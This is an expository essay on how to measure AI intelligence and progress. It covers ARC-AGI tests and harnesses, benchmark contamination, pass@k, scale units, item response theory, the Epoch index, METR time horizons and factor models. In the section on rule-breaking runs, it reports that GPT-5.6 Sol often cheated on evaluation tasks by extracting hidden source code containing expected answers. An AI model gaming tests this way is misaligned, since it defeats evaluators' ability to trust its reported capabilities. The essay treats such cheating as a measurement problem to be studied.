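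*Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) adds that intelligence is this optimisation power divided by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into the agent. On this view natural selection is stupid by human standards, however good its designs, because it uses so much time and so many lives to produce them. The phrase "cross-domain" excludes agents that are efficient at only one thing, such as a pocket calculator.

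Yudkowsky's definition covers money, time and energy, which Chollet's formula leaves out. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as factors that others might add, but he thought information was the most useful one for research. The choice can reverse a ranking, because a system that learns a game from ten examples after a month of computation uses little data but a lot of electricity.

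Dividing by resources also lets an agent raise its ratio by attempting less. An agent that achieves 2 bits using 1 unit of resources scores higher than one that achieves 20 bits using 15, though most people would rather have the second agent's help. Chollet avoids this by fixing the level of skill. A reader's comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a follow-up to Yudkowsky's essay, raises another objection. Using up a resource matters only because the agent could have used it for some other goal, so it makes no sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues its ultimate goals taken as a whole.

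Others think efficiency doesn't matter because finished skill is what affects the world. For example, a company replacing its translators needs good translations, regardless of how much the replacement had to read. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, where they define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal, but he thinks it fails for a system that must handle situations its developers did not plan for.

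It seems right to distinguish an agent's skill from how efficiently it acquired that skill. Its skill shows what it can do today, but its efficiency is better evidence of how it will handle new problems. Its ability to handle new problems matters much less in practice if developers can cheaply train it in every skill anyone needs, but a claim that the agent has become more intelligent is usually also a claim about new problems.

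### The first two ARC tests

Chollet published a test alongside his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid in every pair into the second. The test-taker must apply the same rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

Chollet designed the tasks to fit the definition. Each has its own rule, which limits how much practice helps. The tasks require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which young children have: objects persist, some things pursue goals, small numbers can be counted, and shapes have an inside and an outside. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not prepare for them. He set no limit on computation. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

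If Chollet was right, systems trained on huge amounts of data should have done badly until they could adapt to a new task while attempting it. The early history supports him. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, ever larger language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. That year a competition entry reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, in which a model keeps learning from the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made progress by reasoning at length before answering.

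Other results show that the test did not isolate intelligence as cleanly as Chollet had hoped. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, so some of the score could come from computation and built-in knowledge. In 2025 a network called CompressARC also solved 20% of the tasks in the test's evaluation set. It has only 76,000 adjustable numbers, which start at random values for each puzzle. It then trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. CompressARC is impressively efficient by Chollet's standard, but it can only solve grid puzzles.

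The foundation released harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People needed about five minutes for each, compared with 30 seconds for the old ones. The best competition entry solved 24% at 20 cents a task. Commercial models did better, but Chollet and colleagues report that part of one result came from the software and computing power around the model. Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31% of the tasks at 81 cents each. The same model solved 54% in a harness from the company Poetiq, software that has the model repeatedly check and revise its work, but each task cost $31, or 38 times as much.

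When ARC-AGI-3 appeared a year later, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both earlier tests as effectively saturated, largely because of such harnesses.

### Leaked questions and training for the format

Practice may also explain part of those scores. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, the ARC Prize team gave it grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC material was well represented in its training data.

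Gemini could have prepared for the private questions without seeing them. Hundreds of ARC tasks are public, and developers are allowed to use them. The concern is that the private tasks resemble the public ones closely enough for this preparation to work. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model invents new puzzles of the same kind, solves them, checks the answers automatically, and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, little in a private puzzle will be new to it. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this has happened, whether by accident or on purpose, but they cannot say how much it has added to any model's score.

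Leaked questions and training on the question format require different controls. If the questions have leaked, new questions of the same kind will bring the score back down. New questions won't lower the score if the developers trained the model on that kind of question, because the model really has become better at answering them, though the gain is specific to that kind.

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt studied format training in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). On two popular tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, newer language models outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on material relevant to each test, this advantage largely disappeared, which suggests that it came mostly from more practice. The method equalises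 practice instead of trying to remove it, so it works even when nobody knows what was in the original training data.

In programming, leaks are hard to rule out because the tests often come from public code. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in well-known software projects. For *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models the description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench projects and 53% on projects outside the test. This gap does not prove that models had memorised the answers, because some descriptions reveal the file and the outside projects may have been harder to guess. But a model that can locate a fault without seeing the code is probably relying partly on memory.

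Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change constantly, with new questions written monthly or generated during the test. This helps more against leaked questions than against training on the test's format, because developers can still train for a generator that always produces the same kind of question. The ARC Prize Foundation decided that private tasks must differ in kind from the public ones, and built its third test that way.

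### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, presses keys or clicks, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Of its 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

The score measures efficiency. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI used, then squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI gets 1% for that level. When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a model was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

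The foundation at first wanted to keep harnesses out of its official results, because it thought a truly general system would not need special help with each new task. It had good evidence that harnesses can carry their designers' knowledge. It hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model still scored 0% on another game with the same harness.

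But a model cannot play without software that passes it the screen and remembers what has happened. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official software was a handicap. After each action, that software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes, and when the record grew too long, it dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead. On the public games, the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and the public games are the easier ones, but the comparison isolates the effect of memory fairly well because the model and games stayed the same.

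In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The best score was 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories.

Each figure correctly measures a different system. The lower one is for Astra with a notepad that every company's model gets, and the higher one is for Astra with the memory that OpenAI built for it. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the lower figure is not the score of the model by itself. Similarly, testing a person who forgot her train of thought after every move would not measure her unaided intelligence.

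To decide whether a piece of software belongs to the agent, it helps to ask whether the agent takes it to new tasks and whether it contains answers to this one. OpenAI uses the same kind of memory in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and the memory has no information about the games, so it can reasonably be counted as part of the agent. The Duke harness contains strategies for particular games, which makes it more like a coach's notes. Some tools fall in between. A third harness let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solver and other programs during play. Astra deserves credit for writing them, but the human players couldn't run code, so the comparison with people is no longer fair. The boundary is even harder to draw when an agent rewrites its own harness.

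For a claim of improvement, using the same boundary in both tests matters more than where it lies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also noted that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

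Holding the effort setting fixed would not have kept the amount of computation fixed either. In the Standard harness, a full run cost about $50,000 with reasoning effort at "none" and $26,000 at maximum, presumably because a player that works out the rules wastes fewer moves. An evaluator who wants equal computation has to measure how much computation each agent used.

Astra generally used fewer actions than people but cost more money. In OpenAI's harness at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they completed.

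OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize makes no such claim and points out that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

Counting actions also ignores what an agent knew before the game, because it measures only the experience the agent needs inside it. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a test of this kind should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Astra has far more than a young child's Core Knowledge, and the score doesn't measure how much of its training happened to prepare it for the games. The result is strong evidence that Astra learns unfamiliar games quickly, but weaker evidence of how efficiently it turns everything it has been given into skill, which is what Chollet's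 definition was meant to measure.

### Ability or reliability

A model can also improve by succeeding more consistently at things it could already do. This possibility is central to a dispute about *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding answers that pass a check, making similar answers more likely.

Researchers separate the two kinds of improvement by letting a model try each problem k times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call this measure pass@k. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

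Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, its expected score rises from 10 to 60. With nine attempts, the original model would solve about 61, and with fifty, more than 99, while the trained model would still solve 60. The training has made the model far more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

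Yang Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find. Training on worked answers from a stronger model, by contrast, could enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

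One reply was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and report that it solved some problems on which the original failed however many times it tried. Another reply was that the measure counts lucky guesses. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in twenty attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, with another language model as judge, and found that reinforcement learning then helped even when models were allowed many attempts.

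These results are compatible, because short training on a narrow set of problems may mainly sharpen existing abilities, while longer and more varied training adds some new ones. Yue and colleagues tested particular models and training methods, so their finding does not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

A large k is also a generous standard. It multiplies the computation, and fifty attempts help a user only if something can pick out the right one, as a proof checker can in mathematics.

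Greater reliability can also give an agent a new ability when a task has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a twenty-step task without an error about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so about 82% of the time. A test of single steps would show only a modest gain in reliability, even though the agent has gone from nearly always failing the whole task to usually completing it.

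## Measuring the size of a gain

Suppose one pupil raises her score on a spelling test from 50% to 60%, and another raises his from 90% to 95%. Which pupil improved more depends on the unit of measurement.

| Unit | 50% to 60% | 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 10 | 5 |
| Share of errors removed | 20% | 50% |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The *odds* are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 90% means odds of 9 and a score of 95% means odds of 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

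Each unit suits a different purpose. Points suit a company that earns a fixed sum for every order it handles correctly. The share of errors removed matters more if somebody has to repair every mistake, because going from 90% to 95% halves the repair work. This measure is the same as the share of the remaining gap closed, which some tests of self-improving agents use as their score. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they can still show progress when a score is close to 100%.

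Both pupils improved whichever of the three units is used, but the size of the improvement depends on the unit. This matters when judging which teaching method worked better or whether AI progress has sped up. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that answering such questions requires an *interval scale*, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius is always the same rise in temperature. He argues that AI capability has no such scale, because every available measure captures something related to capability rather than capability itself.

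The problem arises with real results too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The gains are almost equal in percentage points. The failure rate fell by more on the shorter tasks (30%, against 25% on the longer ones), but the log-odds of success rose by more on the longer tasks (1.28, against 1.05 on the shorter ones). An analyst could therefore use the same four success rates to report that the agents improved about equally on both groups of tasks, more on the shorter ones, or more on the longer ones.

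### IQ as a rank

An IQ score gives a person's position in a reference population of the same age, not an amount of intelligence. Test publishers usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, at 15. A score of 130 puts someone in about the top 2%, but it doesn't mean they are 30% more intelligent than someone who scores 100. If publishers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 700 and 500, and the gap would be 40%.

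The same gain in IQ can also produce very different gains in rank. A person who goes from 100 to 103 overtakes about 8 in every 100 people, while one who goes from 133 to 136 overtakes about 6 in every 1,000. Rank also cannot show an improvement that everyone shares. If all children's reasoning improved by the same amount, their average IQ would return to 100 once the publisher tested a new reference group.

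In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, Haier (2014) used these facts to argue against studies claiming that a few weeks of mental training had made people more intelligent. Most of those studies compared IQ-type scores before and after training. Haier objected that a change in test score, unlike a change in weight, is ambiguous. For example, a student who takes the SAT, an American college admission test, while ill will probably score higher when well, without having become more intelligent. He concluded that a compelling claim of increased intelligence requires a *ratio scale*, which has equal units and a true zero, as litres do. No such scale exists for intelligence. Haier suggested that one might come from brain measurements, or from Arthur Jensen's proposal to time simple mental tasks in milliseconds.

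The claim that someone is "more intelligent than before" requires only that the test put the earlier and later person in the right order. People could tell a hot day from a cold one before there were thermometers. "Improved more than the other group" requires an interval scale, and "twice as intelligent" requires a ratio scale. A ratio scale wouldn't have fixed the ill student's first score, which was a bad estimate of her ability. Weight is measured on a ratio scale, and bathroom scales still give the wrong weight for someone wearing boots. Reaction time in milliseconds is also on a ratio scale, but it is a scale of time, and halving someone's reaction time doesn't double their intelligence.

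Haier accepted that some methods avoid many of these difficulties. One is to randomly assign many people to training or no training and test them only afterwards. If the trained group did better on a wide range of held-out tests, that would be good evidence of a general gain, though it wouldn't measure the gain in units of intelligence. He also asked what training achieves if it leaves everyone in the same rank order. That question is easy to answer for height, because children who all grow five centimetres are taller even though their ranks haven't changed.

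### Item response theory

Psychologists try to build better scales with *item response theory*, a set of methods that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who answered what correctly. The simplest version uses this formula:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. Plotted against ability, the chance forms an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest where ability equals difficulty, so a question gives the most information about people whose ability is close to its difficulty. Many versions also give each question its own slope, because some questions separate strong from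 weak test-takers more sharply than others.

The abilities and difficulties are unknown at the start, so a computer guesses them and then adjusts the guesses until they make the recorded answers as probable as possible. A question that only strong test-takers get right ends up with a high difficulty, and a test-taker who gets such questions right ends up with a high ability.

This lets us compare people who took different tests, as long as enough others took both. Suppose Ann gets 73% on an easy test and Ben gets 50% on a hard one. If results from the people who took both show that the hard test's questions are two units more difficult, then Ann is one unit above the easy questions and Ben is two units above them, so Ben has the greater ability despite his lower score.

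In this formula, the log-odds of success equal θ − b. For questions of equal difficulty, a rise from 50% to 60% is therefore a gain of 0.41 units of ability, and a rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75. This doesn't show that log-odds are the correct unit, because it follows from the formula.

The data can't show that equal steps in θ are equal gains in ability. If A stands for e^θ and B for e^b, the formula becomes A / (A + B), which gives exactly the same chance for every person and question, so no test result could support one scale over the other. But when θ rises in equal steps from 0 to 1 to 2, A rises from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4, and its second step is more than twice as large as its first. Item response theory puts people and questions in a common order, but the size of the units depends on which curve the analyst chose.

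### Joining many AI tests

AI researchers have an urgent need for a common scale, because models soon outgrow each *benchmark* (a standard test for AI systems), and few models take the same ones. The research institute Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a question. The formula for a model's average score on a benchmark is an S-shaped curve again:

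Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the public index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

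The best models gained about 0.55 units a year over the whole period. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to change speed once, the best fit had the change in April 2024, with gains of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The faster rate is roughly 16 points a year on the public index, if the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the one fixed at 130. At that rate, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about a year and a half.

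The apparent acceleration may be a false positive. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time on average. But the doubling of speed in 2024 agrees with other evidence, described below.

Progress may have accelerated again since then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that, using public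 models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped once and the rate of progress didn't lastingly change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Lewis's objection also applies here. The claim "1.9 times as fast" depends on a unit gained in 2026 being as large an improvement as a unit gained in 2024, which is an assumption built into the curve.

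The index has other weaknesses. Ho and colleagues think it overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because too few models have done well on them to estimate the curve accurately. Splitting one benchmark into two similar ones effectively doubles its weight, as it did with the programming tests in the four-task example. A single number also cannot show that Claude models do better than their index predicts on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

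### Difficulty in human time

An index value of 150 means little to anyone who hasn't used the models concerned. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats this as another application of item response theory, one that ties ability to something people can interpret, as the Lexile Framework does for reading. METR's method works only for tasks that somebody has timed, whereas Epoch can add any benchmark with enough scores.

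*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task, currently six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the *80% time horizon* is where it crosses 80%.

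Suppose a model's odds of success are even on two-hour tasks and halve whenever the task length doubles. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks, a 67% chance of success, and 4 to 1 on 30-minute tasks, an 80% chance. Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes several times faster. Its success rate averages about half on tasks of that length but varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Almost all the tasks involve software, machine learning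 or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were new to the project, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew it would.

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Using METR's later results, *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about sevenfold if it doubles every 129 days.

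The Epoch index and the time horizon largely agree, even though the index has risen in nearly straight lines and the horizon has grown much faster. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes is approximately e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability on their scale, so a steady rise in C produces exponential growth in the horizon. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, C rose by a factor of 1.7, while the horizon predicted by the formula rose by a factor of 48, from just under 4 minutes to about 3 hours. Neither factor measures how many times more intelligent GPT-5 is. Minutes have a true zero, but they measure human working time, so they have the same limitation as Jensen's milliseconds.

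### Rule-breaking runs and later readings

METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable results for horizons above 16 hours. In that range, a scoring decision can greatly change the result, as METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

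| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring what a model does when given a job, but it may understate what the model could do, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for a different skill. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

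The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the time between doublings would stay the same. The doubling time could be wrong if the error grows with task length, for instance because METR used stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

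In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

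OpenAI's figures for its own research are also much lower than an 11-hour horizon would suggest, with agents completing slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts based on METR's tasks badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Part of the difference may be that two hours of work by an OpenAI researcher who knows the project is probably harder to replace than two hours by a newcomer. Real tasks are also messier, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Difficulty measured in hours is therefore comparable only within one set of tasks and timings.

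### Ceilings, chance and the best of several runs

A test has a *ceiling* when it is too easy to measure further improvement. A pupil who goes from 98% to 100% may have learned more than one who goes from 70% to 85%, but the test can't show it. Scores that bunch near the top are a sign of a ceiling if a harder test still separates the same agents. Faulty questions can put the ceiling below 100%. Strong models that otherwise differ then all fail the same questions. This is partly why METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which a few broken tasks could distort.

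In a fitted measure such as the time horizon, a ceiling appears as a wide confidence interval. When a model completes most of even the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate precisely the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the upper end of the interval rises sharply. Sol's interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

*Sampling error* comes from luck in which questions an agent gets and how it answers them. Suppose an agent scores 50% on 100 random questions and, after more training, 60% on another 100. The standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −4 to 24 points. With 1,000 questions each time, it would run from about 6 to 14. The usual signs that a gain may be due to luck are an interval that includes zero and a gain that disappears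 when someone repeats the test. Giving both versions of the agent the same questions helps, because neither can get an easier set by chance.

The error in measuring one person's IQ is often larger than the gain under discussion. On a test with a reliability of 0.95 (the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions), the standard error of a change is about 4.7 points, so a rise from 100 to 103 is little evidence of a real gain. Haier notes that people chosen for their low scores also tend to do better next time without any help, because some of them were unlucky the first time. Researchers can detect this effect, called *regression to the mean*, by checking whether an untrained group chosen in the same way also improves.

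Selecting the best run makes chance look like a gain. If an agent with a true average of 60% takes ten different 100-question tests, its best score will average about 67% or 68%, though the agent has not changed. Charts that plot only record-setting models have a milder form of this problem, since a lucky measurement can set a record.

The best of several scores can be informative. Haier notes that many colleges give most weight to an applicant's highest SAT score, because illness and other accidents lower scores far more often than anything falsely raises them. But a comparison over time is fair only if the earlier score was also the best of the same number of attempts. If a developer reports a single high score and new runs of the same agent mostly fall below it, that suggests the score was picked from several runs.

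## Separating a general gain from gains on particular tasks

An agent's average score can rise by the same amount whether it improves a little on every test or a lot on one. To tell these cases apart, psychologists predict which tests a general gain should raise most, then compare their prediction with the actual gains.

The expected pattern comes from a *factor model*, which divides every score into two parts:

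Score on a test = loading × general factor + specific part

The general factor is whatever the tests have in common, which for human mental tests is called *g*. The specific part is everything else that affects a test's score, such as skills that only that test requires and luck on the day. The scores and the general factor are both measured in standard deviations from the average.

In the simplest version, the specific parts of different tests are unrelated, so two tests correlate only because both depend on the general factor. Their correlation is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56. The factor accounts for a share of the variance in people's scores on a test equal to the square of that test's loading, which is 64% for a loading of 0.8 and 9% for a loading of 0.3.

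### A worked example

Suppose a group of people takes four tests before and after some training. If the training raises *g* by 0.5 standard deviations and does nothing else, each score should rise by half the test's loading. The table compares these predictions with an invented set of results.

| Test | Loading | Gain if *g* rises by 0.5 | Observed gain | Rise in *g* that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
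| Visual puzzles | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying symbols | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the observed gain divided by the loading. If the gain were purely general, every row would have the same figure, apart from sampling error. Here the figures range from 0 to 1.13, so no single rise in *g* fits them. The group has probably practised visual puzzles.

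The average gain doesn't show this, because it is 0.25 in the observed results and would be 0.30 after the general gain. A standard estimate of *g* is even more misleading. It weights each test by its loading divided by the variance of the test's specific part, so tests with high loadings count most. By this method, the observed gains amount to a rise of 0.63 in *g*, more than the 0.5 in the general case. Practice at visual puzzles distorts the estimate more than practice at any other test would, because visual puzzles are the best guide to *g* among people who have not practised them.

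### Correlating the gains with the loadings

The oldest check, which Arthur Jensen called the method of correlated vectors, is to correlate the gains with the loadings across the tests. If the gain is general, scores should rise most on the tests with the highest loadings, and the correlation should be close to 1. If the gain is specific, there should be no consistent relation, or a negative one when people practised tests with low loadings.

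Critics distrust this method because very different patterns of gains can produce a high correlation. In the example, the observed gains correlate with the loadings at 0.67, although nearly all the improvement is on one test. If people had practised copying symbols instead, and the gains were 0, 0, 0.10 and 0.90, the correlation would be −0.96. The improvement would be equally specific, but the correlation would change because the practised test has a low loading instead of a high one.

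A perfect correlation isn't enough to show a general gain either. Gains of 0.20, 0.10 and 0 and a loss of 0.30 correlate perfectly with the four loadings, yet the average score has not changed. The model requires gains proportional to the loadings, but a correlation measures only how closely the gains and loadings fit some straight line.

Measurement error can also create a correlation between tests' loadings and their gains. A test with a lot of random error has a lower loading, because random error doesn't correlate with anything. It also has a wider spread of scores, so the same improvement in raw marks is a smaller gain in standard deviations. Both the loading and the gain therefore rise with a test's reliability, whatever caused the improvement. Ten tests also provide only ten points for the correlation, however many people took them.

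### Measurement invariance and change in the factor

A stricter method is to check for *measurement invariance*, which means that each test relates to the underlying ability in the same way before and after. To do this, researchers add to the model a baseline for each test, the score they expect from someone whose *g* is at the original average.

They then fit the model to both sets of scores and add restrictions one at a time. First they require the same tests to depend on the same factors on both occasions, then they require equal loadings, and then equal baselines. After each step they check whether the misfit is larger than chance would explain. If the model still fits with equal loadings and baselines, they can attribute the rise in average scores to the factor.

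In the example, the last restriction fails because the baseline for visual puzzles has risen. A person whose *g* has not changed now scores about 0.9 higher on that test, so the same puzzle score indicates a lower *g* than before.

This failure does not rule out a general gain, because training could raise *g* and also teach a trick for one test. If researchers let the baseline for visual puzzles change but hold the others fixed, the estimated rise in *g* here drops from 0.63 to 0.08. They need a reason for choosing which baseline to free, such as knowing what people practised, because otherwise they could keep freeing baselines until they got the answer they wanted.

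Passing the check isn't conclusive either. A small study may fail to detect a moved baseline. Separate lessons for each test could also happen to raise the scores in proportion to the loadings, and no statistical method could distinguish this from a rise in *g*. Held-out tests help because nobody has had lessons for them.

A third method fits the factor to the same people's scores at both times, then estimates the average change in the factor and how much that change varies from person to person. In a randomised trial, if training produces a general gain, the factor should rise more in the trained group than in the control group, and this rise should explain the group's extra gains on individual tests. If the gain is specific, the factor should stay about the same, and the trained group should show a large gain on the practised test that the factor doesn't explain.

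Measuring the change in a common factor improves on subtracting one total score from another, because the difference between two scores contains the random error of both, while the factor is estimated from what several tests have in common. But this requires at least partial measurement invariance. Otherwise, the factor at the end may not be the same quantity as the factor at the start. Psychologists have used these methods to study schooling, mental training and the rise in test scores over generations.

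### From differences between people to change in one person

Factor analysis starts from correlations, which depend on how people differ, not on their average scores. If everybody improved by one standard deviation on every test, the correlations would not change, and neither would the loadings. If everybody had identical abilities, there would be no general factor, however high those abilities were.

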